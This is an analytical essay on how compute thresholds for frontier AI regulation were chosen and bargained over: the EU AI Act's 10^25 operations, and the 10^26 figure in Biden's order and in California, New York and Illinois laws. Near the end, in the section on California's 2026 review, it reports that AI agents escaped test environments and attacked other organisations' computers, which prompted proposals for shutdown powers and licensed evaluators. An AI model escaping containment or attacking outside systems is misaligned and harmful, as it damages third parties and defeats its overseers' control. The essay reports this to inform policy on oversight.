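On 17 October 2023 the Spanish presidency sent the other governments' ambassadors a possible compromise, in a note titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2023). Developers of all foundation models would have transparency duties. Developers of "very capable" models, those with abilities beyond the current state of the art, would also need outside testers and a system for managing risk. The presidency suggested using training compute to identify these models. It gave no figure but said the threshold could match the compute expected to be used to train the best models due for release in 2024 or 2025.

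The presidency listed two other possible measures of a very capable model, the amount of training data and the number of high-risk applications built on it. It also proposed a separate tier for widely used systems, with cutoffs of 10,000 registered business users or 45 million end users. Both figures were in square brackets, which drafters use for numbers not yet settled. The 45 million figure matches the Digital Services Act's cutoff for online platforms, so it was probably a focal point, a number negotiators choose because it is already in use.

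Google (2023) opposed all of this in a paper for the negotiators. It called compute, training data and user numbers unsuitable as criteria, asked the negotiators to reject the tier for widely used systems, and proposed a code of practice for the most advanced models instead.

At the trilogue of 24 October, Parliament dropped its demand for uniform rules, and the institutions seemed close to agreeing on tiers. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) noted that the stricter duties would mainly affect leading providers, most of them from outside Europe. In early November the presidency circulated a more detailed draft with tests for "high-impact" models, which the Commission alone would enforce, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). Parliament's two chief negotiators, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, drafted four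 criteria for a meeting on 9 November. IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria* reports that these included firm thresholds but gives no figures, so Parliament's preferred number at this stage is unknown.

### The paper by France, Germany and Italy

The agreement on tiers then broke down inside the Council. Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* reported that by mid-November several governments, including those of France and Germany, had rejected the presidency's approach. On 19 November the Commission circulated a compromise that kept the tiers but added codes of practice for models with systemic risks. France, Germany and Italy wanted no statutory tier at all, rather than a higher threshold. Kelly's *European AI startups risk being "regulated out of existence"* describes their joint paper of 20 November, which called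 for "mandatory self regulation" of foundation models through codes of conduct. The industry association DigitalEurope welcomed the paper.

On 28 November the presidency sent the ambassadors a new text that kept the upper tier, in a second note titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2023). A model would be presumed to belong in that tier if its training compute exceeded 10^26 operations, which was ten times the figure in the eventual law and the same as the figure in a White House order from a month earlier. A separate presumption would apply if the model had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. If neither presumption applied, the regulator could still designate a model based on its number of parameters, the size or quality of its data, its training cost and its benchmark results.

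The November draft's definition of "high-impact capabilities" was inconsistent with its numerical presumption, which may help to explain what happened next. In October, the presidency had described the upper tier as models beyond the state of the art, but the November draft defined high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, plainly met that definition. But Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10^25 operations, which would have fallen well short of the numerical presumption.

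In a proposal published on 1 December, researchers at Stanford University suggested applying the upper tier to models with a demonstrated impact on society, instead of using a compute figure (Stanford CRFM, 2023). This would have avoided the need to choose a proxy, but the stricter duties would have begun only after a model was in wide use.

### Why three large states needed a fourth

France, Germany and Italy could not block the tier by themselves, even though they had about 47% of the EU's population. The Council adopts laws like the AI Act by a qualified majority, which means at least 55% of the governments (15 of 27), representing at least 65% of the population. Governments representing more than 35% of the population can block a text, but the EU treaties require a blocking minority of this kind to include at least four governments.

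The other 24 governments represented about 53% of the population. This was short of 65%, but they could still have adopted the presidency's text with only three governments opposed. The text would have failed if one more government had joined the opposition, even Malta, with roughly 0.1% of the population. An abstention would have been enough, because only votes in favour count towards the two percentages.

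| Governments not voting in favour | Their share of population | Result |
|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy | About 47% | Text passes |
| The same three and Malta | About 47% | Text fails |
| France, Germany, Malta | About 34% | Text passes |

A group of exactly four is also fragile. If the presidency persuades any one of them, only three are left and the text passes, so Malta's defection would do as much damage as Germany's. The fourth government could have asked for a lot in return for its vote, from the other three or from the presidency. Population gives large states power in the Council, but here the number of governments mattered more.

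No published account identifies a committed fourth opponent. Agence Europe's mention of "several" governments in mid-November suggests there were others, but later reports, such as Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*, name only the three. The three also had more influence than the voting rules gave them. The EU governments had adopted their 2022 position unanimously, and Spain had political reasons not to outvote the EU's three most populous countries. When the ambassadors discussed the presidency's compromise again on 1 December, France, Germany and Italy still did not support it, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*.

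### The deadline and the cost of failure

The final trilogue was due to begin on 6 December. If it had failed, the talks could have continued under Belgium's presidency from January. But Parliament faced an election in June 2024, and officials needed several months to turn a political deal into a finished law. The German Marshall Fund's *A Deal on the EU's AI Act* notes that there was no time for another trilogue before the end of the year, which put all sides under pressure. Continuing the talks into the new year could have led to a later deal or to no AI Act at all, and a deal was becoming less likely.

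The parties had different amounts to lose if negotiations failed. For France, Germany and Italy, failure would have been a good result on foundation models, because without a law there would have been no statutory duties. If models had been the only issue, the three would have had no reason to accept any threshold. But they would also have lost the rest of the Act, including a single set of rules for selling AI systems across the EU. The German government was also under pressure at home. Bareis, in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, quotes a letter in which AI experts warned it on 28 November that an Act weakened by dropping foundation models would be "a historic failure".

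Parliament had more to lose if the talks failed. It would have lost its proposed duties for AI models and its bans on certain uses of AI. Spain would have lost the chance to finish the law during its presidency. Spain's negotiator, Carme Artigas, stressed on the day the talks began that "the important thing is to reach a political agreement" (Eunews, 2023). In Nash's theory of bargaining, a party that loses more from failure has to accept worse terms. If the rules for AI models had been the only issue, the theory would therefore have predicted a very high threshold, or none.

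### What changed between 28 November and 8 December

The result was stricter than the presidency's draft. The talks began at 3 pm on Wednesday 6 December, and the negotiators settled the rules on foundation models before breaking off at 1 pm the next day. The threshold was now 10^25 operations. Agence Europe reported it as "10 yottaflops", mistaking it for a measure of computing speed. It judged that Parliament's approach to the models "seems to have prevailed", but did not report who had proposed the new figure or whether anyone had argued for others.

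Most of the rule's structure came from the presidency, whose power to write the draft seems to have had less effect on the number. The rebuttable presumption, the regulator's power to designate smaller models and the provider's duty to notify the Commission within two weeks were all in the Council of the European Union's November draft and became law. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis published on the site AI-Regulation, likewise traces the deal to proposals by the Commission and the presidency, with substantive elements from Parliament.

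Apart from the number, three changes stand out:

- The cutoff of 10,000 business users no longer put a model in the upper tier automatically. It moved to Annex XIII, the list of criteria that the Commission considers when it designates a model.
- The November draft required every provider of a general-purpose model to carry out standardised evaluations. In the final deal, only providers in the upper tier had to do so.
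- The Commission would update the threshold through delegated acts, as Parliament wanted, and not through the implementing acts that the governments preferred.

The lower threshold brought more models into the upper tier, but the duties for models below it became lighter. This looks like a trade that would have let each side present the result as a success. France, Germany and Italy also got their codes, but as a way for providers to show compliance with the law, not as a replacement for it. Open-source models below the upper tier were exempt from some duties. A leaked compromise with an open-source exemption was already circulating during the talks, according to Reuters' *EU's AI Act could exclude open-source models from regulation* (2023).

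The governments also won exceptions on Friday 8 December for military AI and for some police uses of live facial recognition, which Parliament had wanted to ban. They may have conceded the model rules on Thursday because they expected to gain on other subjects the next day. The order of events fits that explanation, but Agence Europe reported no explicit trade. If there was a trade, the threshold alone is a poor guide to who won the negotiations.

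### The models on each side of the line

Two days after the deal, the German law professor Hacker (2023) wrote in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* that he believed GPT-4, potentially Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded 10^25 operations. He considered the threshold too high and wanted 10^24, which would also have covered GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard. He cited a study by The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, which estimated that compliance would add only about 1% to the development costs of models at that level.

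Even without figures for the European models' training data, the earlier rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token shows how much data they would have needed to reach 10^25 operations. Mistral 7B, which the French company Mistral released in September 2023, has about 7 billion parameters and would have needed about 240 trillion tokens, some 15 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 in 2024. Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral released in the week of the talks, uses about 13 billion parameters for each token and would have needed about 130 trillion tokens. The largest model in the German company Aleph Alpha's Luminous series had 70 billion parameters and would have needed about 24 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 2, a model of the same size released in 2023, used 2 trillion.

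All three European models were therefore far below 10^25, and probably below 10^24 too. To reach 10^24, Mistral 7B would have needed about 24 trillion training tokens, Mixtral 13 trillion and Luminous 2.4 trillion. The choice between 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 made no immediate difference to these models, but it determined how many American models would be in the upper tier and how much European companies could increase their training compute before their models joined them. If a company's compute grows as fast as frontier compute has been growing, each tenfold increase in the threshold gives it about 20 more months.

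### Lobbying and the frontier as explanations

The table orders the documented positions from strictest to most lenient. It leaves out criteria with no clear place on a compute scale, such as user numbers or impact on society.

| Position on the upper tier | Who held it |
|---|---|
| Duties for every foundation model | Parliament, June 2023 |
| 10^24 | Hacker, after the deal |
| **10^25** | **Final agreement, December 2023** |
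| 10^26 | Spanish presidency, 28 November 2023 |
| No statutory tier, only codes | Google; France, Germany and Italy |

Some observers say European companies helped weaken the rules. Wang's undergraduate thesis, *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (2025), argues that Mistral and Aleph Alpha succeeded where large American companies had failed, because their governments trusted them and saw them as important to national competitiveness. An undergraduate thesis carries limited weight, but other sources support parts of its account. Stanford CRFM reported at the time that Mistral had complained loudly about the compliance burden. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, mention rumours that legislators included the open-source exemption partly to help European companies such as Mistral, which was known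 for open models.

This evidence concerns the move from uniform rules to tiers, the codes and the exemptions, and does little to explain why the threshold was 10^25. The last documented change to the number was a tenfold cut, and a company that planned to train much larger models would have wanted a higher threshold. European lobbying also cannot easily explain the choice of 10^25 over 10^24, because the models Hacker named between those numbers were all American. Mistral and Aleph Alpha gained more from the lighter duties below the threshold, which applied to their existing models.

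The better explanation for the number is that the negotiators chose it to cover the most advanced models of the day. The presidency had already tied the threshold to such models in October, and the Commission later gave the same purpose for the final number. The threshold of 10^25 is the highest whole power of ten below Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute. A threshold of 10^26 would probably have covered no model on the market when the deal was announced. That would have been awkward for Parliament, since ChatGPT's popularity was the main reason for adding the rules. Gstrein and colleagues have the impression that legislators at some point stopped considering technical details and wrote down what officials needed to start investigating the biggest models.

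The habit of using whole powers of ten probably mattered too. Every compute figure documented in the 2023 negotiations is a whole power of ten. If the negotiators had chosen the midpoint between 10^25 and 10^26, on either a linear or a logarithmic scale, the presumption would not have applied to GPT-4.

The two explanations overlap because, in December 2023, a threshold that covered only frontier models also covered only American companies. A French or German official could have accepted 10^25 for either reason. Parliament can claim that the number moved in its direction, but 10^25 was much closer to the presidency's 10^26 than to the universal duties Parliament had wanted in June. It is hard to say more precisely whose ideal point it was without knowing who proposed the figure or what Parliament's negotiators had asked for in November.

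### Who can change the number now

Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the member governments did so in May. Under Article 51(3), the European Commission must amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It may raise or lower the number and has said it could also add other thresholds.

A delegated act is a measure that the Commission adopts by itself under powers granted in a law. Article 97 of the AI Act gives Parliament and the Council three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect. Objecting requires a majority of all members in Parliament (currently 361 of 720) or a qualified majority in the Council. Neither can amend the proposal. Under the implementing acts in the November draft, a committee of national officials would have voted on the Commission's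 proposal before its adoption, and Parliament would have had no veto. The presidency told the governments that it intended to insist on implementing acts, but warned that it might have to make concessions.

A minority of large states has much less power to block a delegated act than to block legislation. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy needed one more government to block a threshold in the Council. They would need at least twelve more to block a delegated act there. They could still seek a majority in Parliament, but members from the three countries do not vote as a bloc.

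The default outcome also now suits supporters of regulation rather than opponents. In 2023, a failure to agree meant no threshold, but now it leaves the threshold at 10^25. Because training compute keeps growing, more models cross that line every year, and the law becomes stricter relative to the frontier without anyone voting for it. A company that wants a higher number has to persuade the Commission to propose one and then hope that neither Parliament nor the Council objects, so a campaign group that wants to keep 10^25 has to win over only one of the three institutions.

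The Commission is now the agenda setter in Romer and Rosenthal's sense, since the others can only accept or reject what it proposes. Suppose the pivotal members of Parliament want to raise the threshold from 10^25 operations to about 2.5 × 10^25 (an exponent of 25.4), but would prefer any increase up to about 6.3 × 10^25 (an exponent of 25.8) to no change. The Commission could then raise the threshold to about 6.3 × 10^25, well above the level they want, without their objecting. If it proposed 10^26, they would object and the threshold would stay at 10^25, even though everyone wanted some increase.

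The Commission could also lower the threshold. Two days after the deal, before the law was finalised, Hacker called on it to reduce the figure to 10^24 by delegated act.

### The 2025 guidelines and later proposals

The Commission has since set two further numbers without a vote in Parliament or the Council. It published guidelines on general-purpose models on 18 July 2025, eight days after the final code of practice for their providers (Torchio and Goodger, 2025, *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*). The guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the Act. They do not bind the courts, but providers have good reason to follow them because the Commission enforces the rules for these models.

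As a rough guide, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose, and so within the regime, if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Providers of such models have basic duties on documentation and copyright, while those on systemic risk begin at 10^25. Technology's Legal Edge adds that a smaller or more efficient variant also counts as general-purpose if the larger model it was produced from met the test.

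The other number applies to companies that modify someone else's model. A company becomes the provider of a new model only if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, that would be roughly 1.3 × 10^25, more than the threshold for systemic risk. A company that does not know how much compute the original used can instead use a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk. Few companies that adapt a frontier model for their customers will come close to either figure. The rule therefore leaves most of the responsibility with the original developers, which also suits the many European companies that build on American models.

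The Commission has also said it will draw on work by its in-house scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, when it clarifies how to classify models. Technical experts can therefore influence the threshold in a way they could not during the December talks. The Commission still decides when a change is "necessary", which is partly a judgement about how much regulation is worthwhile.

Pressure to move away from compute continued after the guidelines. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) urged the Commission's AI Office to reconsider compute thresholds because of distillation and specialised small models. Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that supported their project, though the views in the paper are the authors' own.

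Also in November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act. Meyers and colleagues' summary lists delays to parts of the Act, simpler compliance for medium-sized companies and changes to how authorities supervise AI systems built on general-purpose models. None of these changes concerns the compute threshold.

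## The 10^26 line: a White House order and three state laws

President Joe Biden introduced the American threshold of 10^26 operations on 30 October 2023, about five weeks before negotiators in Brussels settled on 10^25. It appeared in Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies instructions on artificial intelligence and, like all executive orders, did not go to a vote in Congress. The order required any company training or planning to train a model above the threshold to tell the federal government about the training, its protections against theft of the model and its safety test results. Biden based these reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require information from companies for national defence.

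The order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and it required companies to report any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. Such a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations at its theoretical top speed, or about a month at a more realistic 40% of that speed. The cluster reports therefore showed the government which companies could soon train a model above the main threshold.

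Biden's order gave no reason for choosing 10^26. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, including employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had already used the figure as an example of a possible cutoff, but this does not establish that the White House took it from the paper. Officials seem to have regarded the number as a stopgap, because the order instructed the Secretary of Commerce to define the reporting criteria and applied 10^26 only until the secretary had done so.

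No publicly known model, including GPT-4, exceeded the threshold at the time. The largest training runs probably did not pass 10^26 operations until 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*, which summarises an international scientific assessment. Biden's threshold therefore placed no burden on existing products but would cover the next generation of frontier models.

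A median or a bargaining solution explains little when one person decides. The president may listen to advisers and companies, but he sets the threshold at whatever number he is willing to sign. Another president can remove it just as easily, as Donald Trump did when he revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule, also using 10^26, in September 2024 but had not finished it. By then, California legislators had already used the number in their own bill.

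### SB 1047 and the $100 million test

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The first version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", the same phrase as in Biden's order. It also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained on that scale in 2024. Developers would have needed a safety protocol before training began and the ability to shut the model down. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

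A model could qualify under either test, so the performance test could only add models to the bill's coverage. During the 2024 session, Wiener replaced it with a cost test. A covered model now had to have used more than 10^26 operations and to have cost more than $100 million in computing power at market prices, so the new test could only narrow the coverage. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited the $100 million figure when it defended the requirements as "not onerous".

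The $100 million cost test could have raised the effective compute threshold without anyone changing the 10^26 in the text. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2024, performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour at 40% of its theoretical speed, so 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 an hour, they cost about $140 million, so any model above 10^26 also meets the cost test. At $1 an hour, they cost only $70 million, and a developer could use about 1.4 × 10^26 operations before the law applied. If the price halved again, the effective threshold would double to about 2.8 × 10^26.

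The bill also set different rules for changing the two numbers. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the compute threshold by regulation, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. Only the Legislature could have changed the $100 million figure, as the committee pointed out. Legislators may have kept control of that figure because it served as a promise to startups and their investors that the law would not apply to them.

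Most of the public argument was about liability and enforcement, so the parties' positions reveal little about which compute threshold they wanted:

- OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models. A company that wants no state law is at the top of the scale whatever number the state proposes.
- Meta, which released its Llama models for anyone to download, objected that developers would be responsible for what other people did with open models.
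- The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator campaigned against the bill on behalf of startups, despite the cost test.
- Anthropic asked in July 2024 for changes, mainly to enforcement. After Wiener had made many of them, it told Newsom in August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.
- The bill's sponsors, which included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the youth organisation Encode Justice, supported it throughout.

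In August, Wiener gave up a planned new regulatory agency and limited the Attorney General's power to sue before any harm had occurred. He also protected companies that spend $10 million or less adapting someone else's model. These amendments gained Anthropic's qualified support and left the 10^26 threshold unchanged. The Legislature passed the bill at the end of the month.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected in his veto message that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". Taken literally, his objections support a lower compute threshold or a test of capability or use, though few of the companies that had asked him for a veto wanted any of these.

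### What the experts advised

On the day of the veto, the Governor of California (2024) published a statement in which Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047, said she looked forward to working with the state. She then co-led the working group that Newsom set up to advise on frontier models. The group published its report in June 2025.

In that report, Bommasani and colleagues focused on how to choose a measure and did not try to settle on a number of operations. They considered compute the most attractive of the measures based on a model's cost, but thought it usually works best in combination with other measures. They thought the right threshold depends on a rule's purpose, so a duty to publish information and a duty to pass an audit need not begin at the same point. They also advised legislators to provide for changes to both the value and the measure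 as the technology develops.

The experts partly agreed with Newsom's objection, but their advice left Wiener free to keep 10^26. Although they had advised against a test based on a company's size alone, company revenue became the main number in dispute in the negotiations that followed.

### How SB 53 changed between July and September 2025

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, required developers to publish information about their safety practices but did not dictate what those practices should be. The version of 8 July 2025 defined a "large developer" as anyone who had trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of revenue. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of that version, *SB 53* (2025), proposed two important amendments for the committee's hearing on 16 July. The first would limit the bill to developers that also had more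 than $100 million in annual revenue, which would spare smaller startups. The second would require those developers to pay for an outside audit every year from 2030, when the committee expected enough auditors to be available.

The committee approved the bill by ten votes to none. Less than two months later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared a second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), for a hearing on 11 September. It listed the changes Wiener had since made "to address opposition concerns". He had raised the revenue test to $500 million, removed the audits, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

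The revenue thresholds have different effects in the two drafts. Under the committee's July amendments, a developer with revenue below $100 million had no duties. Under the September text, a developer with revenue below $500 million still had to publish a basic report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. The table shows the effect on three imaginary companies, each of which has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

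| Annual revenue | Text of 8 July | With the committee's July amendments | Text of 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Full duties | No duties | Basic duties |
| $200 million | Full duties | Full duties, audits from 2030 | Basic duties |
| $1 billion | Full duties | Full duties, audits from 2030 | Full duties, no audits |

The company with $200 million in revenue gained the most from the higher revenue threshold. The smallest company was worse off in September than under the July amendments, even though the threshold had changed in its favour. The increase from $100 million to $500 million made no difference to OpenAI, Google or Meta, whose revenue was far above both figures. They gained instead from the removal of the audits and the lower penalties.

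The compute threshold stayed at 10^26, but a concession reduced the number of models covered. In July, one model above the threshold made a company a large developer, and its duties extended to its other foundation models unless it explained why they posed no material catastrophic risk. In September, the duties applied only to models above 10^26. A company with one very large model and ten smaller ones therefore had to publish reports on one model instead of up to eleven.

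Not every change favoured developers. The July text defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, and the September text lowered the casualty threshold to 50. But the September text also limited several types of reportable incident to those that had caused harm, so companies would have to report less often.

#### The Attorney General's lost power

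Under the July text, California's Attorney General could have redefined "large developer" by regulation from 2027 and updated the definition every year. If the Attorney General did nothing, 10^26 would have remained in force. But the Attorney General could not have extended the law to developers with fewer resources, or to those well behind the frontier, even after finding that they posed a substantial catastrophic risk. The Attorney General could only have reported that finding to the Legislature and proposed a solution.

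Under the September text, the California Department of Technology took over the task from the Attorney General but cannot change the definitions itself. It must recommend by 1 January each year, starting in 2027, whether the Legislature should change them. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the department must consider, in almost the same words as the earlier draft used for the Attorney General. Developers should be able to work out before training whether the law will apply to them, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the result. These criteria favour compute over capability tests.

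This change made 10^26 much harder to replace. The Attorney General could have changed the threshold without the approval of legislators or the governor, but a new threshold now needs a majority in both houses and the governor's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. If the pivotal legislators wanted 10^25 and the governor wanted 10^27, any change from 10^26 would take the threshold further from what one of them wanted, so it would stay where it was.

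The effect of leaving the threshold unchanged is less clear than it was in 2025. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, warned of "scope creep" as cheaper computing and more investment pushed more models over the threshold. The free-market Reason Foundation also wanted regular updates, and its article *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the law's value depends partly on whether the state keeps its definition of "frontier" current. A fixed threshold could instead miss more of the frontier if other developers' models become as efficient as Anthropic's recent ones, most of which took less than 10^26 operations.

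#### Whom Wiener had to satisfy

The Assembly committee had unanimously approved the stricter July version, so its median member is unlikely to be the reason for the later cuts. Newsom is a more likely reason, because he had vetoed Wiener's previous bill and the Legislature had not overridden a veto in more than four decades. In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, Wiener was the agenda setter, and he needed a text that Newsom would prefer to no law.

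The trade associations' positions fit this explanation. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill in September, while the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed it unless Wiener amended it further. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to react to the latest draft. If their positions were up to date, the concessions had not won over the companies' representatives. The concessions may still have made it easier for Newsom to sign the bill, which he did on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

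Newsom's signing of SB 53 also casts doubt on his earlier objection to regulating by size. The law selects models by compute and gives extra duties to companies with high revenue, so it has the feature he criticised in 2024. He may have accepted it because publishing information is a lighter burden than the duties in SB 1047. That would fit his experts' view that a threshold should depend on the rule's purpose. Either way, his veto message is poor evidence of which number he preferred.

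Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September. According to La Nación's *Respaldada por Anthropic*, a short article produced with AI assistance, the company asked the state to extend the compute threshold in future. In its own statement, Anthropic more cautiously described 10^26 as an acceptable starting point that might leave some powerful models uncovered. This suggests that Anthropic already preferred a somewhat lower threshold, and it later proposed 10^25 for a federal law. It still supported the bill because the alternative was no state law.

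The final law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, kept both September figures, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

### New York and Illinois use the same number

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California adopted SB 53. The bill combined the 10^26 threshold with a cost test like the one in SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes with the bill's sponsors. In New York, a governor can sign a bill in exchange for legislators' promise to amend it later, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act on these terms in December.

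| | Passed in June 2025 | Agreed with Hochul in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Financial test | More than $100 million spent on training compute | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |

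The legislature's version also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the developer spent more than $5 million on computing power for the distillation. That clause addressed one of the main weaknesses of a compute threshold. The agreed version follows California's definition of a frontier model, which has no such clause.

Hochul was in much the same position as Newsom. If she vetoed the bill, New York would have no law, which its sponsors wanted to avoid more than she did. Her bargaining position was also better in December than in June, because she could now point to a finished California law that the largest developers already had to follow and ask why New York needed different definitions. The sponsors kept a shorter deadline for incident reports than California's, which is usually 15 days, but gave way on the financial test and the penalties. The compute threshold already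 matched California's.

Illinois adopted the same 10^26 compute threshold in SB 315 in July 2026. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the laws in Illinois and New York as similar to California's. Legislators in each state knew what others had already written, and the threshold goes back to a figure that Biden's officials had meant to replace, so the three state laws are not independent judgements that 10^26 is the right place to begin.

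South Korea's decree implementing its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also uses the 10^26 threshold. It applies the Act's safety duties to systems whose cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 operations, but only if they also meet conditions on how advanced they are and how serious the risks are. In California, crossing the compute threshold is enough to bring a model within the law.

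### Why legislators copied it

Copying another state's threshold gives a legislature a number without a vote on alternatives or a calculation of costs and risks. The earlier threshold also changes what the parties stand to gain from proposing a different one. Suppose California has already set 10^26, New York is choosing its own threshold, and a developer plans one model at 3 × 10^25 operations and another at 3 × 10^26. A New York threshold of 10^25 would create new work for the smaller model. A threshold of 10^27 would exempt the larger model in New York, but the developer would save little because it would still have to prepare most of the same documents for California. The developer therefore has a good reason to oppose a lower number and little reason to fight for a higher one.

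This mechanism can keep a number in place even if it is nobody's first choice. It probably helps to explain the second half of New York's negotiations, when Hochul brought the financial test into line with California's. But it cannot explain why New York's legislators had chosen 10^26. When they passed their bill in June 2025, Trump had already revoked Biden's order and SB 53 was not yet law, so no other American law imposed safety duties at 10^26, and choosing that number could not have saved companies any compliance costs.

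The European Union's rules are another difficulty for this explanation, because developers already had duties there for models above 10^25 when Hochul signed the RAISE Act. If saving compliance costs were the only aim, American states might have chosen 10^25 too, since the developer of a model at 3 × 10^25 sold in Europe already had to assess its risks. The savings would have been smaller than those from matching California, because the EU has different paperwork and lets developers contest the classification. Even so, legislators consistently chose 10^26 over 10^25, though both numbers were well known.

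Legislators may settle on a number as a focal point even if it saves no one money, because colleagues, journalists and lobbyists already recognise it and because they can say that a previous government used it. The wording supports this account. Biden's order, SB 1047 and SB 53 all refer to "integer or floating-point operations", whereas the EU's threshold mentions only floating-point operations, so the drafters evidently worked from earlier American texts. The July version of SB 53 also required the Attorney General to consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards when updating the definition.

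Another possible reason 10^26 survived is that developers liked a threshold that covered few models. This fits the early history well, since in 2023 and 2024 a threshold of 10^26 covered no model known to be on the market, while 10^25 would have covered several. The higher number also suited the bills' supporters, who needed to persuade other legislators that ordinary businesses had nothing to fear.

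This explanation fits later events less well. If it were right, developers who wanted to avoid regulation would have asked for 10^27 once the largest training runs had passed 10^26 in 2025, and the legislature would have agreed. Instead, Wiener made his concessions on revenue, audits and penalties. Some developers may have accepted this because those concessions were worth more to them than a higher threshold. A company that was sure to train models above 10^27 would have gained only a delay from the higher number, but it would benefit from lower penalties for as long as the law lasted.

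Developers preferred narrow coverage, and politicians who wanted to pass a bill had reason to respect that. This helps to explain why 10^26 was easier to accept than 10^25 in 2024. Familiarity better explains why the number then stayed the same while frontier models exceeded it. A more direct test of these explanations would be to observe what developers do when someone influential proposes a different number, since each developer then has to say which one it prefers.

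### The California review of November 2026

In September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations' computers, Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. Jefferson Public Radio noted that some of the measures he now wanted, including a way to shut models down in an emergency, had been in the bill he vetoed two years earlier.

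The Government Operations Agency wrote the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, after consulting the state's emergency services office and four outside experts. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying the Anadolu news agency, dates the report to 16 November and stresses that its recommendations are not binding. The state would set minimum safety standards, and state-licensed independent organisations would check whether companies met them. If a model posed an imminent threat of catastrophe, officials could order the company to shut it down at once. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that companies would have 48 hours, instead of 15 days, to report critical incidents.

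Proposed requirements for outside scrutiny have been weakened and then strengthened, while the compute threshold has not changed. LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session* shows that SB 1047 would have required annual audits from 2026. The July 2025 amendments to SB 53 postponed them to 2030, and Wiener had removed them by September. The 2026 recommendations would bring back a stronger version, with continuous checks by licensed evaluators.

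The state's announcement recommends no new compute threshold, but the choice of who must follow the new standards could matter as much. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to baseline standards for "all AI developers", while UA.News describes duties for major developers of advanced models. If the announcement's wording became law, the standards would also apply to developers below the 10^26 threshold. If the Legislature limited them to the frontier developers defined in SB 53, the 10^26 threshold would determine who faced licensed evaluators and shutdown orders as well as who had to publish reports.

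Heavier duties would give every party a reason to reconsider its preferred threshold, and could move developers and campaign groups further apart. A developer that could tolerate a public report at 10^26 may want a higher number if crossing it means continuous inspection. A campaign group may want a lower one, because a model that escapes coverage would also escape a shutdown order.

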